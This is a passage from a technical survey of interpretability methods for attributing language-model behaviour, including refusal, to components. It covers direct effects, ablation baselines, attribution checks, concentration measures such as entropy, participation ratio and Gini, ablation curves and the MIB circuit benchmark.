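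Direct effects are easy to compute because the final vector is a sum of what the parts write. If part $i$ writes the vector $c_i$ at the last token, and $r_t$ is the direction that raises the logit of token $t$ after the final rescaling, the direct effect is

$$d_i = c_i \cdot r_t$$

One run gives this score for every part. The score measures the part's contribution to the logit, with the amount of rescaling held fixed. *IG-Lens* (2026) instead divides up the probability layer by layer, by integrating gradients through the rescaling step.

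The formula favours late layers because they produce the answer in the form that the final step uses, whereas much of the early layers' effect comes from supplying information to later layers. In tests on maths problems with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that layers in the second half of the network influenced later computation less than layers in the first half. The gaps between direct and total effects should therefore be largest in early layers.

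In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) measured the bias in a 12-layer model built like GPT-2 small. The parts were individual neurons and single channels of attention heads. The later half of the network received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half, but the two halves were almost equally important when judged by the effect of removing parts. Removing the top 16 parts changed 32% of predictions for the later half and 29% for the earlier half.

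The same measurement doesn't always show this bias in models that other groups trained. In eleven of those models, the last quarter of the layers held between 55% and 93% of the parts that made up 90% of the direct contribution. Oskin also searched for small sets of parts that could produce a prediction alone, and 28% to 76% of the parts in those sets were in the last quarter. An even spread would give 25%, so late layers probably matter more, though the search drew its candidates from the direct scores and may share some of their bias.

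Direct scores are also zero for parts that act at earlier tokens, since only the last token's vector produces the next word. This is a serious omission for refusal, because the model may recognize a harmful request while reading it. Reblitz-Richardson's head counts for OLMo-3 rest on direct scores, so they cover the heads that deliver the decision. If a head detects the harm and passes this information on, its score includes only the direct effect of its own output.

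Tracing credit backward from the late parts to the parts that feed them helps, but it has its own bias. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, traced credit this way in GPT-2 small on the task of predicting who receives an object. Parts in layer 0 received high credit on every prompt, whether or not it contained the task. By contrast, parts of the known circuit in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the contributors 30 to 70 percentage points less often on matched prompts without the task. Scores from a single prompt can't reveal this difference, so researchers should compare them with scores from a contrasting prompt.

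### What to put in place of a removed part

Activation patching replaces a part's activation with its value on a contrasting prompt. When no good contrast exists, researchers can instead set the activation to zero, to its average over many prompts, or to its value on a randomly chosen prompt (resampling). Each of these alternatives can disrupt the model in ways unrelated to losing the part's information.

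Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information deletion and the extra damage spoofing. Spoofing happens when the replacement makes the model treat the prompt as a different one, or gives later layers a combination of signals they never met in training. To reduce it, they search for the constant that does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, L\bigl(M(x;\, a_i \to a),\; M(x)\bigr)$$

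Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's output on prompt $x$, $M(x;\, a_i \to a)$ is its output with part $i$ set to $a$, and $L$ measures how far apart the two are. The search for $a$ starts from the average and improves it by gradient descent. Because $a$ is the same for every prompt, it carries no information about any particular prompt.

When GPT-2 small had to identify who receives an object, optimal ablation of the median part did 11% as much damage as zeroing it, 18% as much as resampling it and 33% as much as replacing it with its mean. Most of the damage measured by the standard methods on this task was therefore due to spoofing. Optimal ablation's ranking of the parts was also the closest to the ranking from patching with a matched prompt, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for mean replacement and 0.59 for zeroing.

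The choice of replacement can also change how localized a behaviour looks. Li and Janson repeated an experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL that hides the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then restores a few layers to measure how much of the correct answer's probability returns. When random noise hid the subject, as in the original experiment, restoring five neighbouring attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20% of the lost probability. When an optimal constant replaced the subject, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 43%. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 2% on average, compared with 7% under noise. Recall therefore looked much more concentrated with the optimal constant, which disrupts the model less than noise does.

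In a test on circuits with 1,000 connections kept, the best circuit's output was 32% closer to the full model's under optimal ablation than under patching from matched prompts, and 62% closer than under mean ablation. Part of this gain could come from fitting many constants, which gives the search some freedom to restore the behaviour.

Replacing a part's activity with the least damaging constant can also hide its role in refusal. If every prompt in the sample is harmful, a part that signals "harmful" may have nearly the same activity on all of them. The least damaging constant then reproduces that signal, so removing the part appears to have no effect. Mean ablation has the same problem. Including both harmful and harmless requests in the sample avoids it, because no single constant can be right for both.

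Optimal ablation has not become standard. Two years later, Oskin lists zero, the mean and resampled values as the three common replacements for a removed part's output. The choice hardly mattered in that study's removal tests, where results differed by at most seven percentage points. It mattered much more in tests of whether a few parts are sufficient, because those tests replace nearly everything else. Oskin used zeros and checked them against a replacement that predicts each layer's output from its input with a fixed linear map. The sufficient sets had a median of 16 parts with zeros and 18 with the linear map, so zeroing alone doesn't seem to explain why the sets were small.

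### Choosing a method

The right method depends mostly on the number and size of the parts. Kramár and colleagues expect gradients to work better for neurons and heads than for whole layers, because patching a layer makes a larger change and the response is less likely to be linear. There are also few enough layers to patch them all.

| Method | Cost for $n$ parts on one prompt pair | Best use |
|---|---|---|
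| Activation patching | about $n$ forward passes | layers, a few hundred heads, and checking a shortlist |
| Attribution patching | two forward passes and one backward pass | a first look at many neurons, heads or features |
| Integrated gradients, $S$ steps | about $S$ backward passes together, $nS$ separately | parts whose effect levels off |
| Relevance patching | about the same as attribution patching | a second fast estimate, especially for MLP outputs |
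| Shapley value | up to $2^n$ runs | dividing credit among a few interacting parts |
| Direct effect | one forward pass | finding the parts that write the answer |

The best replacement value usually comes from a matched contrasting prompt, because this removes the information of interest and leaves most of the rest in place. Optimal ablation is a good alternative when researchers can't construct such prompts and have enough compute for the search. For a quick test, zero and the mean are acceptable, and researchers should preferably report results for both.

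### Checking fast scores against real interventions

Researchers usually check estimated scores by patching the parts that score highest. This catches parts whose scores are too high, but it misses important parts that scored too low to be checked. In GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang found a head that ranked seventh by its true effect and 27th by attribution patching, so a check of the top 20 would not have included it.

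A better check also patches a random sample of the parts with low scores. Suppose a model has 1,000 parts, and the top ten have effects totalling 6 when patched. The fast method estimates a total effect of 2 for the other 990, so the top ten seem to account for 75%. The researcher patches 99 of the 990 at random and finds effects totalling 0.4, which implies about 4 for the whole group. The top ten's share is then 60%, so the decision is less localized than it seemed from the fast scores.

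Patching a sample of the parts can correct the estimated scores as well as test them. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) sort the parts by estimated effect, patch a few from each level, and add the median error to the estimates for the unpatched parts. In Gemma 2 9B, this made the average error 17% to 26% lower than using the same computing time to patch only the top-scoring parts. The errors also tend to recur across prompts, so corrections learned from a few prompts can be applied to new ones. On factual recall, this cut the error in each attention head's average effect by 75% to 79%.

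Researchers can also use gradients to flag estimates that may be wrong. Zhang and Wang flag a part when their correction term is large relative to the original estimate. In Pythia-410M, this caught 89% of the parts whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged parts had errors that large. They also flag any part whose estimate is exactly 0, as in the $\min(a, 1)$ example, though a one-step correction would leave that estimate at 0.

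Kramár and colleagues put an upper bound, at a chosen level of confidence, on the largest effect a study could have missed. They patch random subsets of the parts outside the top group and compare the results with and without each part. The bound assumes that effects roughly add up, so it is least reliable when parts can compensate for one another.

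## Summarizing the scores in one number

To compare two behaviours or two models, a researcher usually has to reduce a long list of scores to a single number. Several formulas do this, but which of two lists comes out as more concentrated can depend on the formula, mostly because the formulas give different weight to small scores and unused parts.

Each formula starts from the parts' shares of the total. If part $i$ has a score $s_i$ of zero or more, its share is

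$$p_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

These are true shares of the behaviour only if the scores add up to the whole effect, as Shapley values do. The example below uses ten attention heads with shares of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05, and 0.02 for each of the other five.

### Entropy and effective numbers

Entropy measures how evenly the shares are spread:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The entropy $H$ is 0 when one part has the whole total and $\ln N$ when all $N$ parts have equal shares. Dividing $H$ by $\ln N$ gives normalized entropy, which runs from 0 (fully concentrated) to 1 (perfectly even). For the ten heads, $H$ is 1.46 and $\ln 10$ is 2.30, so normalized entropy is 0.63.

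The exponential of the entropy, $e^H$, is easier to interpret than $H$. If $n$ parts have equal shares and the rest have none, $H = \ln n$, so $e^H = n$. For uneven shares, $e^H$ is the number of equally important parts that would give the same entropy. This is called the effective number of parts. For the ten heads it is 4.3.

The participation ratio is another effective number:

$$N_{\text{PR}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i s_i\right)^2}{\sum_i s_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

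The participation ratio also equals $n$ for $n$ equal parts, but for the ten heads it is 1/0.387, or 2.6. (Researchers use the same formula on eigenvalues to count dimensions.) Squaring shrinks small shares much more than large ones, so the top head supplies 0.36 of the 0.387 sum. If a single head with a share of 0.1 replaced the five smallest heads, the entropy-based number would fall from 4.3 to 3.7, but the participation ratio would fall only from 2.6 to 2.5. A large gap between the two numbers is therefore a sign of many small contributors.

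### Top-k share and the Gini coefficient

The share held by the top $k$ parts, $C(k)$, is the simplest summary. In the example, the top head holds 60%, the top three hold 80% and the top five hold 90%. Researchers can also fix the share and report how many parts are needed to reach it. Oskin counts the parts that make up 90% of the direct contribution, which would be five here.

The cut-off is arbitrary, so it is worth trying several. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) call a learned feature a "query specialist" if, in at least one head, it would direct over 95% of its attention to ten features. They found a similar pattern across layers with a cut-off as low as 25%.

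A few top-$k$ shares also limit how large the participation ratio can be. For refusal in OLMo-3, the shares given earlier were 11.7% for the top head, 45% for the top ten and 80% for the top 67. If no head has a negative score, the ratio is at most about 35, which assumes equal scores within each of those groups, since any unevenness would lower it. Two quite different-sounding summaries, "at most 35 heads" and "67 heads for 80%", can therefore describe the same scores.

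The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth, takes every share into account. With the shares sorted from smallest to largest, so that $p_{(1)}$ is the smallest, it is

$$G = \frac{2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} i\,p_{(i)} - \frac{N+1}{N}$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all shares are equal and $1 - 1/N$ when one of the $N$ parts has everything. The ten heads have a Gini coefficient of 0.63, out of a possible 0.9. This matches their normalized entropy only by coincidence, since a high Gini coefficient means that the scores are concentrated, while a high entropy means that they are spread out.

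A Gini coefficient is only as informative as the scores that go into it. *MAGIC* (2026) computes it from attention weights to detect hallucinations in models that answer questions about medical images. That coefficient measures how concentrated an attention head's weights are, but not whether the head affects the answer.

### Unused parts and copies

The table shows how the numbers respond to three changes in the ten-head example.

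| Change | Normalized entropy | Effective number (entropy) | Effective number (participation ratio) | Gini | Top-3 share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 0.63 | 80% |
| Square every score | 0.15 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.87 | 98% |
| Split each head into two equal halves | 0.72 | 8.6 | 5.2 | 0.63 | 65% |
| Add 990 parts that score zero | 0.21 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 0.996 | 80% |

Adding parts that do nothing makes the decision look far more localized by normalized entropy and Gini, but doesn't change either effective number. Splitting the heads doubles the effective numbers and leaves Gini the same.

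Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, propose six tests for a measure of concentration:

- Moving some of a larger score to a smaller one, without reversing their order, lowers it ("Robin Hood").
- Multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change it ("scaling").
- Adding the same amount to every score lowers it ("rising tide").
- Duplicating the whole list doesn't change it ("cloning").
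- Making one score ever larger raises it ("Bill Gates").
- Adding parts that score zero raises it ("babies").

Of the 15 measures they compared, only the Gini coefficient passed all six tests. The inverse square root of the participation ratio, another of the 15, failed cloning and babies. They also list it as failing rising tide, but this looks like a mistake, because in their own example, raising scores of 1, 3 and 5 to 1.5, 3.5 and 5.5 lowers the measure from 0.66 to 0.64, as the test requires. Normalized entropy, which differs from their entropy measures, fails only cloning.

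These results don't make Gini the best choice for measuring localization, because it isn't clear that a measure should pass the babies test. If ten heads carry out a refusal, a researcher has ten heads to inspect, whether the model has 100 heads or 1,000. An effective number measures that count. Gini and normalized entropy are closer to measuring the fraction of the model involved, which is also reasonable to measure but depends on how many idle parts the researcher includes.

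No measure can have every desirable property. Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure that passes Robin Hood, scaling and cloning must also pass babies. A list with a single part that scores 1 shows why. Cloning it gives scores of 1 and 1, which must count as equally concentrated. Moving all of one score to the other gives 2 and 0, which must count as more concentrated. Scaling turns this into 1 and 0 without changing the concentration, so adding an unused part to the original list must raise its measured concentration. A measure that is unaffected by unused parts must therefore fail at least one of Robin Hood, scaling and cloning.

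### Entropy in small networks

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) use normalized entropy as an "index of distributed computation". They score neurons by Shapley values, which can be negative, and square the scores before computing shares. In the table, squaring alone lowers the ten heads' normalized entropy from 0.63 to 0.15, so this index isn't comparable with entropies computed from unsquared scores.

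One experiment used small networks with 5 to 200 hidden neurons, trained to recognize handwritten digits. Some were trained with regularization, a penalty on large weights. The index was higher without regularization at every size, and the results of removing neurons agreed with this. In networks with 200 neurons, removing the 40 highest-scoring ones reduced accuracy to chance in the regularized networks, but only to 50% in the others. Removing the other 160 neurons did not reduce accuracy in the regularized networks. Training choices can therefore change how concentrated a computation is, at least in small networks.

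The index also fell as the networks grew, with or without regularization. This is harder to interpret, because dividing by $\ln N$ can lower the index even when the number of important neurons stays the same. Forty equally important neurons have a normalized entropy of 0.94 in a network of 50 neurons and 0.70 in a network of 200. An effective number would show whether the number of important neurons had changed.

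Dixit and colleagues also computed Shapley values for a language model, Mixtral 8x7B, but did not compute the index for it. Each of the model's 32 layers has eight experts, which are alternative feed-forward blocks, and uses two of them for each token. The researchers scored all 256 experts on arithmetic, then removed some and tested the model on school maths problems. Its accuracy on these was normally about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts cut accuracy by 14%, and removing a single high-scoring expert cut it by about as much.

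Removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero. A few of those 40 could be responsible for most of the loss, so this doesn't show that all of them matter. Still, the contrast between one expert and 70 is strong evidence that contributions are very uneven.

### Entropy over layers after fine-tuning

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) use normalized entropy to compare two kinds of score. They fine-tuned four models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. For each layer, they measured how much fine-tuning had changed its attention patterns, and added up the attribution patching scores of its connections.

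Normalized entropy over layers ranged from 0.40 to 0.74 for the causal scores and was consistently higher for the attention changes. In a model with 16 layers, such as Llama-3.2-1B, 0.40 would correspond to about three equally important layers and 0.74 to about eight. The layers that changed most were often not the ones with the highest causal scores, so where fine-tuning changed a model is a poor guide to which layers produce the behaviour.

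The gap between the two entropies is less reliable because the causal totals include only the 400 highest-scoring connections, and discarding low scores tends to lower entropy. The attention changes have no such cut-off. In the example, keeping only the top three of the ten heads would lower normalized entropy from 0.63 to 0.32.

The researchers' checks give mixed evidence about how concentrated the causal scores are. Keeping only the top 400 connections preserved at least 90% of performance, which suggests the scores are concentrated. But patching 400 random connections lowered performance by 44% to 67%, compared with 79% to 86% for the top 400, so many of the other connections probably matter too.

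### Negative scores

Some parts of a model make the behaviour less likely. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) studies a model that classifies prompts as harmless or as injection attacks, which try to override a model's instructions. Some of its attention heads push towards one answer and some towards the other. A refusal can presumably involve the same conflict, with some heads pushing towards refusing and others towards helping.

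The formulas don't work when some scores are negative. If three heads score 5, 4 and −4, the total is 5, so the top head holds 100% of it and the top two hold 180%. The participation ratio is 25/57, or 0.44, which would mean less than one head. Entropy is undefined, because a negative share has no logarithm.

Researchers can drop the negative scores, which gives a participation ratio of 2.0 here, or take absolute values, which gives 3.0. Squaring the scores, as Dixit and colleagues do, also removes the signs but gives the largest scores even more weight.

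This choice can reverse a result, as Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. They trained language models to report the activity of one of their own neurons. They then ablated one attention head at a time and measured how much less closely the reports matched the neuron's activity, both when that activity arose naturally and when the researchers had inserted its value.

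Tang and colleagues summarized the scores with the participation ratio, because the number of heads that could carry the signal varied with the neuron's layer. When they counted only heads that helped, reports of inserted values depended on fewer heads than reports of natural activity. When they used the scores' absolute values, reports of inserted values involved more heads. Giving only one of these results would be misleading, because the first is about how many heads support the report and the second is about how many affect it at all.

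### Noise that looks like a distributed mechanism

Small errors in many scores can make a localized decision look distributed. Suppose one part has an effect of 1 and 10,000 others have no effect, but each of the others' estimates is off by 0.001 in either direction. The absolute values of these errors add up to 10, so the only part with an effect seems to hold just about 9% of the total. The participation ratio is 120, the entropy-based effective number is about 5,900, and normalized entropy is 0.94.

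Squaring the scores first would lower normalized entropy to 0.02, which is much closer to the truth. But if the 10,000 small effects were real and all pushed the same way, they would account for 10/11 of the behaviour, and squaring would hide them. The summary number is the same in both cases.

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chooses between short-term and long-term options, such as products that a company can ship this quarter and technologies that will matter in 20 years. They scored individual heads and neurons with EAP-IG, and no head or neuron accounted for more than 0.1% of the total. (Another passage in the paper gives a looser limit of about 1%.) They describe the mechanism as highly diffuse, but leave open whether the diffuseness comes from the model or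 from a limitation of the method.

The same decision looked much more concentrated when the researchers patched whole attention and MLP blocks, using 71 pairs of prompts about investments. Four blocks accounted for most of the effect, led by the attention block in layer 24. This doesn't refute the first result, because the parts, the prompts and the scoring method were all different. The size of the parts probably explains more of the difference than the method does, since EAP-IG highlighted many of the same blocks on the investment prompts. Thousands of neurons can each contribute a tiny share of an effect that is large for their block.

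Researchers can detect noise by scoring the parts separately on two halves of the prompts. A real effect should have a similar size and the same sign in both halves, while a random error is as likely to change sign as not. Researchers can also choose the top $k$ parts using one half and measure their share using the other, so that the random errors that put a part in the top $k$ don't also inflate its share. Neither check catches systematic errors. If a gradient underestimates a part's effect on every prompt, the error will appear in both halves, so researchers still need to patch some parts directly.

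### Averaging over prompts

Most studies average each part's score over many prompts before summarizing. If different prompts use different parts, the average can look distributed even though each decision is localized.

Suppose that on each of 100 prompts, one shared part supplies 30% of the effect and another part, which no other prompt uses, supplies 70%. The participation ratio is 1.7 on every prompt. Averaging the shares across prompts raises the ratio to 10.5, because the shared part keeps its 30% while each of the 100 other parts drops to 0.7%. The averaged ranking is misleading too, because it puts the shared part first when that part is second on every prompt.

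This is a realistic concern for refusal too, because the circuits Li and Subramani found rarely shared neurons from one example to the next.

The effective number is worth computing both for each prompt and for the averaged scores. If it is 5 for a typical prompt but 50 for the averaged scores, the model probably uses different parts for different prompts. If it is 50 for both, either individual decisions are distributed or the scores are noisy.

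### What to report with the number

The participation ratio and the entropy-based effective number are good defaults, because they have a simple meaning and don't depend on how many idle parts the researcher counted. It is best to report both, together with the total number of parts and $C(k)$ for a few values of $k$. Readers also need to know whether the researcher squared the scores, dropped any, or removed their signs.

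Plotting the sorted scores recovers much of the detail lost in a single number, and plotting them by layer shows where the important parts are. Two models could have the same effective number with their important heads at opposite ends of the network. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) removed attention heads one at a time and measured the damage. In Llama-3, a few heads mattered far more than the rest, notably in layers 11 to 14 and in the first and last few layers. In Mistral, the critical heads were mostly in layers 0 to 5, and scores in the deeper layers were more even.

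Researchers should also report this number for control behaviours. An effective number of 20 heads for refusal is not evidence of a special refusal mechanism if arithmetic and grammar also give 20.

Researchers should also report how well the model performs. One of Oskin's training runs collapsed and produced a model that did far worse than the others at predicting the last word of a passage. By the 90% count, this model had the most localized computation possible, with a single part responsible for each prediction. Other runs that narrowly missed the quality standard had normal counts, so the count did not reveal these milder failures.

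## Ablation curves and circuit size

Scores for single parts don't show what happens when several parts are missing at once, because parts can depend on or stand in for one another. Researchers therefore rank the parts and test them in growing sets. They can remove the top $k$ parts and measure the damage, or keep only the top $k$ and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Plotting each result against $k$ gives two curves, and a circuit's size is usually the value of $k$ at a chosen point on one of them.

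### Removing parts and keeping parts

Let $P$ be all the parts, $T_k$ the top $k$, and $m(S)$ the behaviour when only the parts in $S$ work normally. Damage and faithfulness are then

$$D(k) = 1 - \frac{m(P \setminus T_k)}{m(P)} \qquad F(k) = \frac{m(T_k) - m(\varnothing)}{m(P) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Damage is the necessity score defined earlier, computed for every $k$. Faithfulness is the sufficiency score, corrected for the model's performance when every part is ablated, $m(\varnothing)$. Suppose a model answers 80% of four-choice questions correctly, and a useless circuit gets 25% right by guessing. The correction lowers that circuit's score from 25/80, or 31%, to $F = 0$.

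*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) reports both kinds of result for a small model trained on children's stories. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. It keeps 95% of that probability when every MLP neuron except 11 is set to zero, and 20% when only those 11 are set to zero. The paper doesn't subtract a value for the empty circuit. The 11 neurons are therefore nearly sufficient and largely necessary for this one prediction.

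The two curves can also disagree completely. The table shows three imaginary mechanisms with 20 parts each.

| Mechanism | Parts removed for 80% damage | Parts kept for 90% faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Each part adds 1/20 of the output | 16 | 18 |
| Any one part produces the whole output | 20 | 1 |
| The output needs all 20 parts | 1 | 20 |

If removing one part destroys a behaviour, the mechanism could still have 20 parts, all of them essential. Showing that only a few parts carry out a behaviour therefore requires both the faithfulness curve and the damage curve.

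### Reading off a size

Suppose a researcher tests sets of 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 heads. Damage is 0.55 with 2 heads removed and 0.82 with 5. Faithfulness is 0.75 with 10 heads kept and 0.91 with 20. Among the tested sizes, 5 is the fewest heads whose removal causes 80% damage, and 20 is the fewest that keep 90% faithfulness. The true minimums could be as low as 3 and 11, because the researcher tested no sizes between 2 and 5 or between 10 and 20.

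Damage can exceed 1 when the model scores the wrong answer above the right one, and faithfulness can exceed 1 when the circuit leaves out parts that worked against the right answer. Either curve can also fall as $k$ grows, so it is better to show the whole curve than only the first crossing. Comparing the damage curve with one for random sets of the same size shows how much of the damage is specific to the chosen parts.

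These sizes also depend on the ranking. A poor ranking puts useless parts near the top, which inflates both counts. To prove that no smaller circuit works, a researcher has to test every subset of the circuit's connections, and a circuit with 13 connections has 8,192 subsets. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, ran this test on 19 small circuits and found that 11 were as small as possible and the other eight contained unnecessary connections.

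### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares methods for finding circuits without fixing a threshold. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, test each method's circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, and compute two areas. With $q$ as the share of connections kept:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 F(q)\,dq \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - F(q)|\,dq$$

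CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. Suppose faithfulness is 0.5 over the first tenth of the range of circuit sizes, 1.5 over the next half and 1 over the rest. CPR is then 0.05 + 0.75 + 0.4, or 1.2, which is a high score. CMD is 0.05 + 0.25, or 0.3. The 0.25 comes from the sizes where faithfulness is above 1, which CMD penalises because a circuit that favours the right answer more strongly than the model does is a poor description of the model. CMD is probably the better choice for refusal, where some parts of the model push towards refusing and others towards helping.

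Neither area is very sensitive to the size of a small circuit. If faithfulness jumps from 0 to 1 at 1% of the connections, CMD is 0.01, and if it jumps at 5%, CMD is 0.05. The second circuit is five times larger, but the scores differ by only 0.04 on a scale where random circuits score about 0.7.

Mueller and colleagues tested four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, on four kinds of task: predicting who receives an object, arithmetic, questions about the colours of objects, and science exams. The version of EAP-IG that moves all the parts along the path together did best on average, with a CMD between 0 and 0.22. A version that stops at each layer's activity and a method that learns which connections to keep did nearly as well. Circuits of whole parts did much worse than circuits of connections, partly because the scoring counts including a part as including every connection that leaves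 it.

Patching every connection exactly did not reliably give better circuits than estimating the effects. On the task about who receives an object, exact patching had a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 small and 0.49 in Qwen 2.5 0.5B. Mueller and colleagues note that they could run it on fewer examples, and that the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing many. Taking replacement values from matched contrasting prompts gave better circuits than using average or optimal values, but the benchmark tests circuits with the same contrasting prompts, which favours methods that use them to find circuits.

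A later competition on the benchmark improved some of these scores. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe eight methods from three teams. Averaging the scores from four methods gave the best CPR overall. For GPT-2 small on the task about who receives an object, it reached 2.43, compared with 2.30 for patching every connection exactly and 1.85 for EAP-IG. Dropping connections whose scores changed sign between samples of the data improved CMD on several tasks, but did badly on colour questions in Llama, where its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method clearly won. A CPR of 2.43 means that the circuits, averaged over sizes, favoured the right answer more than twice as strongly as the full model did, so they are good at the task but not faithful to the model in the ordinary sense.

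### One head that breaks factual recall

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) uses damage curves to argue that a model's type of attention has more effect than its size on how localized its circuits are. It compares Pythia models, in which every attention head has its own keys and values (the vectors that determine what a head can attend to and copy), with Qwen2.5 models, in which groups of six or seven heads share them. The table gives the number of ablations needed for 80% damage.

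| Model | Who receives an object | Induction | Facts this model knows | Facts its whole family knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that shared keys and values concentrate circuits into one or two heads. The differences in the table are large, but the conclusion has several problems.

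Head ablations aren't comparable between Qwen and Pythia, because ablating one head in Qwen silences every head that shares its values. In each Qwen model, the top five heads for the task of identifying who receives an object are in one group, so they are probably one ablation listed five times. If the six induction ablations in Qwen2.5-1.5B hit six different groups, they silenced 36 of its 336 heads, compared with 22 of 384 in Pythia-1.4B. By this count, induction would be less concentrated in Qwen.

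Ablation may also damage the model's processing in general, not just the behavior being studied. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, the same group in layer 0, the first layer, is the most important one both for factual recall and for working out who receives an object. Ablating it in the 1.5B model reduced accuracy on facts to 1.7%. The two tasks have little in common beyond needing the input to be processed properly, so this group is more likely to support processing in general than to store facts. As a control, Venkatesh ablated random heads in the middle layers, which did no damage. So not every ablation breaks the model, but ablating the layer 0 group could still impair every task. Testing that ablation on arithmetic and ordinary text would help show whether it does.

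Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. The factual prompts were also sentences to complete for Pythia but questions for Qwen. To isolate the effect of shared keys and values, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models with and without them.

The paper is also inconsistent about factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Its table and one sentence of the text give one ablation for 80% damage, but another sentence gives eight. If eight is correct, the single-head result doesn't hold for all three Qwen models. If one is correct, the number of ablations doesn't change between 0.5B and 1.5B, and the "phase transition" the paper describes there is only a move from layer 4 to layer 0.

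The Qwen result is still informative because it identifies a bottleneck, a group of heads that two tasks require. But Venkatesh measured only the damage curve, and the third row of the imaginary example also has a bottleneck. Nobody has shown that these heads can recall facts when most of the others are ablated, so the evidence doesn't establish a localized circuit.

### Prompts and thresholds change the size

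Pythia-6.9B loses 80% of its accuracy on the 357 facts it gets right after four heads are ablated, but it takes 93 to do the same on the 84 facts that all three Pythia models get right, even though the kind of task and the threshold are the same. The shared facts are easier, and the right answer leads by a wider margin on them, 1.10 on average against 0.65. Accuracy changes only when that margin is gone, so some of the extra heads may be needed because the margin is larger, not because the computation is more distributed. A refusal study that compared blatantly harmful requests with borderline ones could have the same problem.

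The choice of threshold can even reverse a comparison between two models. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained two copies of GPT-2 small further on the same billion tokens. One copy had ordinary training. The other had adversarial training, in which the model learns to withstand small changes to the token vectors that are chosen to worsen its predictions. Both copies were still more than 99% accurate at identifying who receives an object. The table shows how many of the 32,491 connections each model's circuit contained when it first reached a given faithfulness.

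| Faithfulness | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Adversarial training | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

At 70%, the ordinary model has the smaller circuit. At 95%, its circuit is eight times larger and takes up about half of the model's connections. The area under the faithfulness curve favours the ordinary model, at 0.87 against 0.60, so reporting only the area would lead to the opposite conclusion from reporting only the 95% circuit. A plausible explanation is that the ordinary model has a compact core and a long tail of small contributions, and that adversarial training removed much of the tail.

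Elimadi counts only sets with at least 85% faithfulness as circuits, and under that rule the adversarially trained model never has the larger circuit. The threshold is reasonable but is a convention, and the tested sizes are so far apart that circuits recorded as tied could differ in size by almost a factor of two. The advantage at high faithfulness seems robust. It appeared in every adversarially trained model that met the study's criteria, and again with different training text, with circuits two to eight times smaller.

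### Different circuits for one computation

Circuits can differ in size without differing in mechanism. The 75 copying circuits from Bayat Makou and colleagues, described earlier, varied in size but shared a core that accounted for almost all of their performance. The researchers also swapped internal activity between prompts with rare and common tokens, and found that the model could use either. The same pattern appeared in a smaller test on subject-verb agreement. The main test could miss a very small advantage for a circuit on its own group of tokens, but it would usually have detected one of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

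The search method they used, ACDC, helps explain this. It goes through the connections and removes each one if doing so hardly changes the output. Suppose connections $a$ and $b$ are interchangeable. If the search reaches $a$ first, it can remove $a$ safely, and $b$ then becomes essential. If a slightly different set of prompts makes $a$ look more important, the search keeps $a$ and removes $b$, giving a different circuit for the same model. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

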